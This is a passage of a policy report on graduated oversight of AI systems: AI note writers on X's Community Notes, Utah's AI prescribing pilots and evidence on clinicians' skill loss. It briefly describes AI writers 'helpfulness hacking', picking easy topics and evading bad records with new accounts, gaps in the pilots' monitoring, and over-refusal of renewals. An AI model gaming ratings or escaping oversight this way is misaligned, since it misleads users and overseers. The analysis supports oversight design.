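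X's own AI system, the Community Writer, checks its ratings every minute and does this. The reason Miller and colleagues give is that it saves volunteers' time, and it does. Rewarding a writer for withdrawing its mistakes is also better than punishing it, as Progressive Trust does. But the writer's limit then partly measures how well it predicts rejection, so a writer that deletes nothing will look worse even if its notes are equally good.

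### How people rate AI-written notes

Two studies seem to conflict on whether AI notes do better than human ones. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers September 2025 to March 2026, when 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes. X showed 18.0% of these notes and 8.9% of human notes. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones.

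The choice of posts probably explains much of the difference. AI writers work from feeds of posts that users have already flagged, while people write notes on any post, including ones few others will see. R Street Institute compares notes on different posts, so its figures may reflect the posts as much as the writers.

Li and Bakker's comparison has the opposite problem. Their AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, and where both kinds of note existed, 66% of the human notes came first. The median human note received 51 ratings and the median AI note 22, and having fewer ratings lowers the AI notes' scores. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. The difference in how many AI and human notes would have been shown was not statistically significant.

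Individual raters also slightly preferred the AI notes. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note won 54% of the rest. On the scale from 0 to 1, the AI notes' advantage was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters.

The main complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary. On posts with both AI and human notes, 37% of critical ratings of AI notes included this complaint, compared with 26% for human notes. R Street Institute gives examples of an AI writer correcting jokes as though they were factual claims.

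R Street Institute also reports that, among notes that received a verdict, people found 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones helpful. From this it projects that about 6,200 of 7,040 neglected AI notes would be shown if enough people rated them. The institute calls this projection conservative, but it rests on the assumption that neglected notes are as good as those with verdicts. They may well be worse, because contributors may skip notes they don't find helpful.

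According to X's older guide, Community Notes stopped counting people's ratings if they had written fewer than five helpful notes for each unhelpful one. In R Street Institute's data, AI notes had 7.9 helpful verdicts for each unhelpful one, and human notes had 2.2. As a group, AI writers would therefore pass this test if they could rate, and human writers would fail it. The test applies only to people whose own notes have been rated, so most raters would not face it. X bars AI systems from rating because they are AI, whatever their record. Li and colleagues justify this by arguing that people trust the system because a diverse group of humans judges the notes.

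### What happened to human writers

People initially kept up their output, writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month during the R Street Institute's study, while AI output rose from 93 notes in September to 8,109 in February.

By June 2026 the Community Writer alone was producing 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown, while using 22% of the ratings. Miller and colleagues describe AI writing as an addition to human work. Among posts with a shown note, 42% had no human proposal and 30% had no AI proposal.

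These shares don't measure what people would have written without the AI notes. In September 2026, X showed 86% more notes a day than just before the first AI writer arrived. If the Community Writer still supplied 52% of them, everybody else supplied 0.48 × 1.86 = 0.89 times the old total, so the number of shown notes by human writers would have fallen by at least 11%. This estimate is rough because it combines a June share with a September total, and because interest in fact-checking varies with the news.

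A fall need not be a problem if people are only skipping posts that already have a good AI note. But Li and colleagues worried that human writers might lose motivation, and that raters might then lose it too. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study in which having a note published made first-time writers 5% more likely to continue. If AI systems write most of the notes that are easy to get published, fewer newcomers will get that encouragement. X still needs those newcomers as raters, even if it no longer needs their notes.

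Having people and AI systems write notes together has not worked especially well so far. De and colleagues studied 19,146 versions of Collaborative Notes and found that human feedback generally made them more helpful. But X showed these notes less often than notes written by people or AI systems alone, partly because too few people took part.

### Agreement is not truth

Community Notes rates a note as helpful when people who usually disagree find it helpful. Their agreement is good evidence of accuracy on some topics. In a study that Miller and colleagues cite, 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. But this bridging method only corrects for biases that divide the raters. If left and right share a false belief, a note repeating it could score well, and raters who objected would damage their records.

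Accurate notes can also fail to appear because their topic is divisive. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report that X never showed 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election.

AI writers could widen the gap between a note's helpfulness and its accuracy. Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write polished notes that win approval without being accurate. X now trains one of the Community Writer's models on what people previously found helpful. In Li and Bakker's field test, raters praised the AI notes' sources and neutral language, but raters who criticized notes called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often (24% and 23% of critical ratings). The AI notes' advantage therefore seems to have come from presentation and sourcing. Nobody independently checked whether they were more accurate.

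The limits on AI writers also encourage them to choose easy topics, much as histocracy rewards people for voting on easy cases. A writer with a 20% hit rate on health hoaxes can submit ten times as many notes as one with a 10% hit rate on elections, even if the second writer's notes are equally accurate and more useful. The Community Writer uses a model to predict which posts will get a shown note, and it skips 83% of posts in the largest feed. This saves raters' time but may leave the most contested claims to people. AI writers do still write about politics, and R Street Institute found that 15.8% of their political notes were shown, compared with 5.7% of human ones.

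### Blocking a note is easier than promoting one

If ten right-leaning contributors agree to reject note B from the earlier example, support on the right falls from 15 of 20 to 15 of 30. The note term falls to (0.75 + 0.5)/2 − 0.3 = 0.325, which is low enough to hide the note even though 60 people on the left and 15 on the right found it helpful.

Promoting note A is harder because its supporters need votes from the other side, but they could use accounts that have built up a right-leaning rating history. With the viewpoints fixed as before, 14 such accounts would be enough to raise the note term above 0.40.

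Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes an apparent case of blocking. A note refuting a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy earned helpful status in about three hours. The owner of a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers then urged subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and it lost that status after about a day. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the subscribers caused the change. Mohammadi and colleagues also report that, in a study with more than 15,000 simulated datasets, a small fraction of bad raters could keep helpful notes from ever being published.

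Rater scores give little protection against this. If the blockers keep the note from getting a verdict, their ratings of it don't enter their records. They can also keep their scores high by rating uncontroversial notes honestly.

### Why newcomers start with little power

A contributor with a bad record may try to come back under a new name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, players meet a different partner each round and either cooperate or cheat. Everyone can see the record attached to a name, but players can change names freely.

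If players trusted newcomers as much as veterans, someone could cheat, change names and be trusted again. Cooperation therefore requires newcomers to accept worse treatment until they have built a record. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues, and they prove that no other stable arrangement does substantially better when people can change names freely. Honest newcomers are treated worse too, because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats.

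On X, a new AI writer may submit ten notes a day until it has submitted 20. After that, its daily limit can't exceed five notes or five times its daily average over the last 30 days, whichever is higher. If days before it started count as zero, even a writer with an ideal record would need about five weeks to reach the maximum of 500 notes a day. A writer already at the maximum would lose the chance to submit about 14,000 notes by starting again, which should discourage it from sacrificing its reputation for a few dishonest notes.

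But the deterrent fails for writers whose records are already bad. An AI writer that X has limited to two notes a day could open a new account and submit ten. Its operator would need another X account with a verified phone number and email address, and the AI would have to pass the 50-note test again, but it can write those notes very cheaply. To remove the incentive completely, X would have to allow new writers no more notes a day than the worst existing ones, which would make honest newcomers wait even longer.

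The six-month rule slows people's return, although someone who plans ahead can prepare several accounts at once. Li and colleagues suggest using methods that protect privacy to verify that each rating account belongs to a different human being. Friedman and Resnick proposed something similar, a pseudonym that each person can get once and never replace. Newcomers could then start with more trust, because a bad record would follow its owner. But people who had earned a bad record through honest mistakes, or by being right when most raters were wrong, would also be stuck with it.

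## Utah's prescribing pilots: oversight that loosens by case count

Utah lets a few companies test AI systems that prescribe medicine. At first, physicians approve every prescription. Later they review prescriptions only after the AI system has sent them out, and finally they check only a sample. A regulator agrees with each company on the thresholds for moving to the next stage and has to approve each move. On X, by contrast, software adjusts an AI writer's daily limit automatically.

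The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, is the regulator. Together with the agency that licenses doctors, it can waive particular state rules for one company for up to 12 months, with an option to extend. The company accepts limits on what its system may do and files monthly reports.

### Renewing old prescriptions

The first of these systems, from the company Doctronic, began renewing prescriptions in January 2026. Patients prove their identity, photograph their pill bottle or its label, and answer questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The system then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

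The three phases come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The draft measures how often physicians agree with the system but sets no minimum rate. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a similar pilot by Legion Health requires physician agreement on more than 98% of the first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

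| Pilot | Physicians approve first | Physicians review every case afterwards | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% sample each month |
| Legion Health, renewals | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly sample |
| Nolla Health, acne | First 100 patients | Up to 500 patients | 10% sample each month |

The early results are mostly reassuring but limited. About three months after the launch, the office reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had heard of no serious safety incidents. Where physicians disagreed with the system, the risk was "minor-to-moderate" at worst. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. After five months, state data showed that physicians agreed with most of the system's recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in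 Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, adds that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other.

The office has since changed how it counts. Under the original rule, the system could leave the first phase after 250 cases of any kind, an average of 1.3 for each of the 192 drugs on the agreement's list. Now each group of medications has to reach 250 filled prescriptions before that group can advance, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This is a clear improvement, because 250 renewals of allergy tablets no longer help the system gain authority over heart drugs. But the agreement's list puts aspirin in the same class as powerful blood thinners such as rivaroxaban. If the office uses those classes as its groups, the system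 could reach 250 mostly by renewing aspirin.

### New prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI system from Nolla Health issue initial prescriptions, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* for Becker's Hospital Review. Patients answer questions about their health and photograph their faces. The system then grades their acne and chooses a treatment.

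ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it. In the next stage, for up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews all of them afterwards, at least weekly. Reports differ on whether the 500 include the first 100. After that, a physician reviews a monthly sample of 10%, plus every case that involves a side effect or is escalated to a human.

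To advance to the next stage, the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage must also last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. The pilot started on 5 October, so it can't reach the final stage before 28 December.

### What a clean record of this length can rule out

The table uses the rule of three to show the highest failure rate not ruled out at each of the pilots' thresholds. The last column shows how many failures that rate would produce among 10,000 later patients.

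| Cases without a failure | Threshold | 95% upper bound | Failures in 10,000 patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nolla, end of stage one | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | Doctronic, original phase one | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | Nolla, end of stage two | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 | Doctronic, original phase two | 0.24% | 24 |

A failure rate of 60 in 10,000 may well be acceptable for mild reactions to an acne cream, since the skin recovers when the patient stops using it, but it would be a disaster for fatal drug interactions. Even a much lower rate of deaths would probably not show up in the record. If the system causes one death per 10,000 patients, the chance of seeing at least one among the first 500 is only about 5%. The system would almost certainly pass, and would then cause about ten deaths among the next 100,000 patients. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would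 take about 300,000 patients without a death.

Even these figures are too optimistic for drug interactions, because most patients don't take the drugs that interact. Doctronic's list includes both rivaroxaban and ibuprofen, which together raise the risk of serious bleeding. If only two of the first 250 patients take both, only two cases test whether the system notices the interaction. Passing both tests is compatible with missing it up to 78% of the time.

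### Deaths on the road

Self-driving cars raise the same problem on a larger scale. The figure of 275 million miles without a death, mentioned earlier, comes from a 2016 calculation by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock at the research organisation RAND. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the rule of three gives

3/(1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years just to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. To estimate their death rate to within 20%, they would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles.

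Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has driven far more than any test fleet of that size could. It reports 127 million driverless miles through September 2025, with about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than it estimates human drivers would have had in the same areas. This is strong evidence, because serious injuries are common enough to compare over that distance. The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker, because at the national rate human drivers would average about 1.4 deaths over that distance and would have none about a quarter of the time. The cars' software also changed during that period, so the figures cover a series of systems rather than just the current one.

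Utah could borrow one part of Waymo's method and compare the AI system with people on harms that are serious but not extremely rare. For renewals, these might include missed blood tests and emergency visits for bleeding. The pilots' main measure is whether physicians agree with the system, which doesn't show whether its patients do better or worse than those whose doctors renew their prescriptions. Harm from a drug is also harder to count than a crash, because a stroke may result from the wrong medicine or from the patient's illness.

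### A short list of drugs

Since a few hundred cases can't rule out rare disasters, Utah also limits what the systems may prescribe. Nolla's system may prescribe only creams and other topical treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe oral drugs, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. It must also turn away or refer minors, patients with severe acne, and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding.

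These limits make the system's mistakes less harmful from the first patient, however good the system is. A good record does something different, which is to lower our estimate of how often the system makes mistakes. If it chose the wrong treatment one time in five but could prescribe only mild creams, the usual result would be irritated skin or acne that doesn't improve. If it could also prescribe isotretinoin, the same error rate could do permanent damage.

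Doctronic's system may only continue a treatment that a physician chose, which removes the risk of a wrong first diagnosis. But its drugs are much more dangerous than Nolla's. The original list included flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats and can also cause them. The office has since removed it, along with butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets. Removing a dangerous drug is much quicker than collecting enough cases to show that the system handles it safely.

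The limits can fail, such as when a patient doesn't know she is pregnant or the software overlooks her answer. The office therefore requires the system to miss none of its "hard stops", the conditions under which it must not prescribe, before it can advance. Again, the number of relevant cases is small. If ten of the first 100 applicants should have triggered a hard stop, catching all ten would still be consistent with a true miss rate of up to 26%. The company could test this much better, without putting anyone at risk, by running thousands of invented patients through the software.

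Outsiders have already attacked Doctronic's system. According to the office, they reported potential vulnerabilities, but the guardrails made harm to ordinary users unlikely, and hard stops prevented the system from dispensing controlled substances.

### What counts as a failure

The pilots use two definitions of failure: a serious adverse event, which is a bad outcome for a patient, and a disagreement, which means that a physician would have decided differently, whatever happened to the patient.

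Nolla's 95% threshold allows five disagreements in the first 100 cases, which is compatible with a long-run disagreement rate of about 10%. Some of these may be matters of taste, such as which of two creams to try first, but another could be a dangerous mistake. Doctronic's reports rate the risk of each disagreement, which seems more useful than the percentage alone, although the company supplies the ratings. The state's slides list independent validation of the reported data as one of the improvements to the pilot.

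The physician can also agree with the system when it is wrong, because the physician sees the history that the system collected and may not know what it failed to ask. Drug Topics (2026) reported the criticism that the system can't measure a patient's blood pressure, as a pharmacist could. Many drugs on Doctronic's list treat high blood pressure, and a physician who looks at the same file has no better way of knowing that one has stopped working. Using two physicians, as Nolla does at first, helps when one is careless but not when both lack the same information.

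Evidence from before the launch has similar limits. Doctronic's proposal cites a study, co-written by the company's chief executive, of 500 urgent-care consultations. The system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of them. The study found no "clinical hallucinations" (invented medical facts), but with 500 consultations, the true rate could still be 0.6%. Treating urgent-care patients is also a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner for another 90 days.

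Wrongly refusing a renewal can also be a failure. The state's slides describe the system's overcaution as "good", but Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle defends the pilot partly on the grounds that missed medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. If he is right, refusing too many renewals could lead to deaths. The system passes doubtful cases to a physician, so a refusal should usually mean only a delay, but the record should include patients who run out of tablets while they wait.

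The agreement tracks how many eligible requests the system approves but sets no target. A company that wanted a better figure might make its system approve more doubtful cases. The office says in its FAQ that companies gain nothing by referring fewer cases to humans, but its renewal agreement contains no specific rule to ensure this.

### Harms that arrive late

Irritated skin shows up within days, but other harms take longer to appear than the stages last. If Nolla's first 100 patients join at an even pace over four weeks, the company will have followed them for an average of only two weeks when the stage ends. Acne creams usually need two or three months to show whether they work. The 12-week minimum for both stages together is more reasonable, but patients who join near the end will still have had little follow-up. Weekly check-ins should help if patients keep answering.

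Some harms may never appear in a patient's file. Overuse of clindamycin, for example, can make bacteria resistant to it, which may harm someone other than the patient.

Mistakes in renewals can take longer to show. A patient may receive 90 days of tablets, and a missed kidney test may cause no visible harm until long after they run out. Doctronic's agreement counts patients but sets no minimum time, so a popular service could finish a phase before its first patients had used up their tablets. A better rule would count a case only after a fixed period of follow-up, perhaps 90 days for a renewal. This would slow promotion, and the companies would have to pay physicians to review more prescriptions in the meantime.

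### Going back to closer review

The office has a clear rule for demoting pilots like Nolla's. After a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, stop automatic prescribing and return to full physician review. A single event is enough to trigger the rule, which makes sense for severe harms because waiting for a second would mean another injured patient.

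Gradual decline is harder to notice. Suppose Nolla's system writes 300 prescriptions a month in the final stage and a physician checks 30. If the share of wrong prescriptions rose from 2% to 6%, the expected number of errors in the sample would rise from 0.6 to 1.8, and a difference that small could easily be chance. The office requires a review of every reported disagreement, but its FAQ doesn't give an agreement rate below which prescriptions would again need approval in advance. Combining several months of samples would detect a decline more reliably.

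Doctronic's agreement has no automatic demotion. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the office can demand more detailed reports and a plan to fix the problem, and can cancel the agreement if the plan is inadequate. It can also end the pilot at any time for any reason. These powers are broad, but someone has to notice a problem and decide to use them.

Neither that agreement nor the FAQ restarts the count after a software update. In its proposal, Doctronic promises "continuous improvement", using clinical outcomes to train the system. By patient 1,250, the system may differ a good deal from the one physicians supervised at the start. Rerunning old cases on each new version, as suggested for Progressive Trust, may be practical for Nolla. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested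 more than 10,000 cases before launch. Nolla could use those cases as the test if physicians have established the right answers.

### Critics, defenders and the name on the prescription

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately because they were concerned that the system would authorise renewals without necessary clinical oversight. The state refused the next day because physicians were still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it hardly answers the board's objection, which was to later phases. The state offered to review data with the board, which has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP).

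Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect given "something that is not human a medical license". He and other experts don't necessarily oppose AI prescribing, but they want standards as rigorous as those for human doctors (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). The office replies that it doesn't license any AI system and that a physician's name is on every prescription.

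The physician's name on a prescription matters less than it appears to, because in the later stages the physician may not see the prescription until after the AI system has sent it, if at all. In this report's terms, the system has the authority even though a human signs. Under Doctronic's agreement, the licensing agency won't enforce several conduct rules against a physician who merely lends a name to the AI system's renewals and has no direct contact with the patient, which gives that physician less reason to supervise closely. The FAQ nevertheless says that the licensing standards for responsible professionals remain "untouched".

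Patients can still sue, but it is less certain who would have to pay. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford University who is also on the state's advisory group for AI in healthcare, told Marketplace that courts have not settled whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026). Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI system.

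Defenders of the pilots argue that the present system also harms people. Zach Boyd, who directs the office, points to long waits, high prices and a shortage of health workers. Fadul would like dermatologists to spend less time on basic acne and more on melanoma. These are good reasons to run the pilots, but they don't show how many cases are enough to justify loosening oversight. A fair test should also count the patients who would otherwise have gone untreated.

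The companies already hope to expand their services. Fadul would like to treat acne patients from the age of 13 and sees promise in tests for influenza and urinary tract infections. Results from adults using acne creams would provide little evidence about either expansion. For the longer term, the state's slides suggest a path modelled on medical careers. An AI system would pass a federal evaluation, complete a supervised "digital residency", and then face continuing enforcement by the agency that licenses doctors.

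## Doctors: years of practice, number of cases and skill lost to AI

Utah judges its AI prescribers largely by whether physicians agree with them, a method that relies on the physicians being skilled themselves. Most people assume that doctors improve with years in practice, and Mill's three-year rule rests on a similar assumption about other occupations. Medicine is a good field for testing this assumption because researchers can compare doctors' experience with their patients' outcomes.

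### Years in practice

Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected 62 evaluations of how doctors' performance varies with age or years in practice. In 32 of them, older or more experienced doctors did worse on every outcome. In another 13, they did worse on some outcomes and no differently on the rest. Thirteen found no link, two found that performance rose and then fell, and only two found that older or more experienced doctors did better.

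Younger doctors did better in all 12 evaluations of medical knowledge. In one of them, doctors under 40 were more likely to believe in heart-attack treatments that trials had shown to work, and less likely to believe in ones that research had discredited.

Only seven studies looked at what happened to patients. The strongest covered 39,007 heart attack patients treated by 4,546 doctors. Mortality rose by 0.5% for each year since the doctor graduated, after adjustment for the patient's risk and the doctor's specialty and caseload. The standard error was 0.27%, so the data are only just compatible with no increase.

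Choudhry and colleagues counted results without pooling them, so a weak effect counts as much as a strong one. Comparing older and younger doctors at one point in time also can't show whether individual doctors get worse. A doctor who graduated in 1970 may have forgotten nothing but never learned what medical schools taught in 1995.

A later review, *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality*, reported better results for experienced doctors. It found no clear link between experience and overall quality, but more experienced doctors gave safer care, particularly in surgery. This supports supervising beginners closely, but not giving a doctor with 30 years in practice more authority than one with ten.

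### Number of cases

Years in practice and number of cases are easy to confuse, because both grow over a career. Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues (2017), in *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US*, partly separated the two. They studied 736,537 hospital admissions of patients aged 65 or over, treated by 18,854 hospitalists (doctors who specialise in hospital care). Work shifts largely determined which doctor a patient got, so older doctors probably did not attract sicker patients.

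After adjustment, 10.8% of patients whose doctor was under 40 died within 30 days, compared with 12.1% of those whose doctor was 60 or over. If age caused the difference, that would be one extra death for every 77 patients. But among doctors who treated many patients, age was not linked to patient mortality.

Frequent practice may keep older doctors' skills up to date, or the older doctors who can still manage a heavy caseload may have been better or healthier to begin with. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, but in either case, a hospital that knew a doctor's caseload would learn little more from their age.

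Evidence that caseload matters comes mostly from surgery. In *Disproportionately high failure to rescue rates after resection for colorectal cancer*, 6.3% of patients died in the German hospitals that did the fewest colorectal cancer operations (about 20 a year), compared with 3.8% in those that did the most (about 137). Patients in the low-volume hospitals were older and frailer, which explains part of the gap. The figures also cover whole hospitals, and a busy hospital may have better nursing and equipment as well as more practised surgeons. *Do older surgeons have safer hands?* cites a US study that tried to separate the surgeon's effect from the hospital's, and attributed much of the improved survival after open-heart surgery and pancreatic operations to the number of operations the individual surgeon did.

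Outside surgery, the results vary. In *The influence of hospital volume and physician volume on early mortality*, patients whose doctors had treated the most leukaemia cases had about a tenth of the risk of dying within 30 days, although the 95% interval runs from 2% to 65%. Hospital volume made no difference. *Clinician Volume and Outcomes Among Patients Admitted to Nursing Homes* found no meaningful difference in outcomes between patients of clinicians who saw many nursing home patients and those of clinicians who saw few, even though more than half of the clinicians saw fewer than ten a year.

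Caseload therefore seems a better stand-in for skill than years, at least for difficult procedures, but neither is a record of judged outcomes.

### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

Colonoscopy is one area where hospitals can measure skill more directly. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates tend to develop fewer cancers later.

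Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used this measure at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres then switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

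| Period | AI on or off | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The share of examinations without AI in which doctors found an adenoma fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 examinations. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the missed growths may have been mostly less dangerous.

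Years since graduation did not significantly predict detection. The study included only 19 doctors, all of them experienced, so it was very unlikely to find a modest effect.

### What a before-and-after comparison can show

Detection fell by more than chance would easily explain. The comparison includes only doctors who worked in both periods, so a change of staff can't be the cause. The fall also remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

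But a before-and-after study can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes at the same time. Poland also suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, pointed out that a heavier workload could have made the doctors hurried or tired.

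The results with AI switched on fit this explanation fairly well. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. In Poland, detection with AI was 25.3%, lower than before the AI arrived, though the difference could be due to chance. Busier doctors or different patients would lower detection both with and without AI. Lost skill could produce the same pattern only if the AI failed to make up for it.

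A comparison group of similar centres without AI would have helped a great deal. If their detection had also fallen that winter, AI would be an unlikely cause.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less focused without it. Lack of practice is a less likely reason, because the doctors still did 648 examinations without AI in the second period, not counting the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived. Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors may have changed their habits. A change in habits may be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

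### Studies from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
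|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Neither group's results differed significantly between the periods before and after the period with AI, once the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors.

This is evidence against lasting damage, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, which may be the ones that doctors miss when their attention slips. Pedersen and colleagues stress that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The effect may therefore disappear once the AI is gone.

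The Japanese results fit this explanation less well. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a hospital that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years. Doctors worked in both kinds of room throughout, much as in Poland, yet detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived even kept improving in the rooms without it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the same researchers suggest that these doctors may have learned from the AI. But doctors can improve over three years for many reasons, and the study had no comparison group that never used AI.

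The Polish researchers have since described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials. So the evidence that AI erodes endoscopists' skill is weak and mixed. It also comes mostly from doctors who still practiced a good deal without AI, whereas an AI system with authority might take over nearly all of a doctor's cases.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had relied on an automated system (not AI) for more than ten years. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

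### How losing cases can lead to losing authority

A simple model shows how lost practice could turn into lost authority. Suppose a clinic has 400 cases a year, all with clear yes-or-no answers, and one doctor decides them all. If the doctor handles n cases a year, let their error rate eventually settle at

error rate = 5% + 10% × 0.5^(n/100).

In the model, a doctor with no practice gets 15% of cases wrong, and each additional 100 cases a year halves the gap between the doctor's error rate and 5%. These numbers are invented, but the shape of the curve loosely follows *Quality of care associated with number of cases seen*, a study of Japanese trainees in which quality rose quickly over the first 100 to 200 cases and then levelled off. The study counted all the cases a trainee had ever seen rather than cases per year, so the model also assumes that skill fades without recent practice.

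At 400 cases a year, the doctor gets 5.6% wrong. The clinic now installs an AI system that gets 8% wrong. The system is worse than the doctor, but if auditors check 20 cases from each, there is a 26% chance that they find fewer errors by the system. Suppose this happens and the clinic gives the system 90% of the cases.

The doctor's caseload falls from 400 to 40, and their error rate gradually rises to 12.6%. At the next review, the AI system really is better, with an error rate of 8%, so the clinic gives it the last 40 cases too.

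| Cases the AI decides | Cases left for the doctor | Doctor's error rate | Errors a year if the AI gets 8% wrong | Errors a year if the AI gets 4% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 5.6% | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 200 | 7.5% | 31.0 | 23.0 |
| 90% | 40 | 12.6% | 33.8 | 19.4 |
| All | 0 | 15.0% | 32.0 | 16.0 |

With the 8% system, the evidence justifies the final step, which reduces the clinic's errors from 33.8 to 32 a year. But the clinic made only 22.5 errors a year before it installed the AI system. The record measures how good the doctor is with 40 cases a year, but the clinic needs to know how good the doctor would be with 400.

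When an organisation weights decision-makers by their records, early luck can mislead it until it collects more verdicts. If it wrongly favours the AI system at first and doctors lose skill as a result, more verdicts would only confirm the AI system's lead, because the doctors would by then actually be worse.

The doctor's record also becomes less informative with fewer cases. The 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 4% to 8% with 22 errors in 400 cases, but from about 4% to 27% with five errors in 40. A doctor who kept all their skill would still record an error rate above 8% in about 19% of years at 40 cases a year, compared with about 2% at 400.

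### Which assumptions drive the loop

The loop depends most on the assumption that skill fades. If the doctor still got only 5.6% wrong with 40 cases a year, a fair comparison would eventually favour the doctor, and the clinic would return the cases. Skill may well last at low caseloads in work such as nursing-home care, where caseload seems to matter little.

Giving an AI system authority gradually is also safer than giving it 90% of the cases at once, provided that each step lasts long enough for any loss of skill to show. With an error rate of 8%, the AI system is more accurate than any doctor who has fewer than about 174 cases a year. If the clinic had started by giving it half of the cases, the doctor would have kept 200 and remained slightly more accurate, with an error rate of 7.5%. Later reviews would then tend to return cases to the doctor.

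The comparison must also be fair, which it won't be if the AI system leaves the hard cases to the doctor. *Do older surgeons have safer hands?* mentions research on thyroid operations in which researchers had to correct for a similar imbalance, because more experienced surgeons took more complicated cases.

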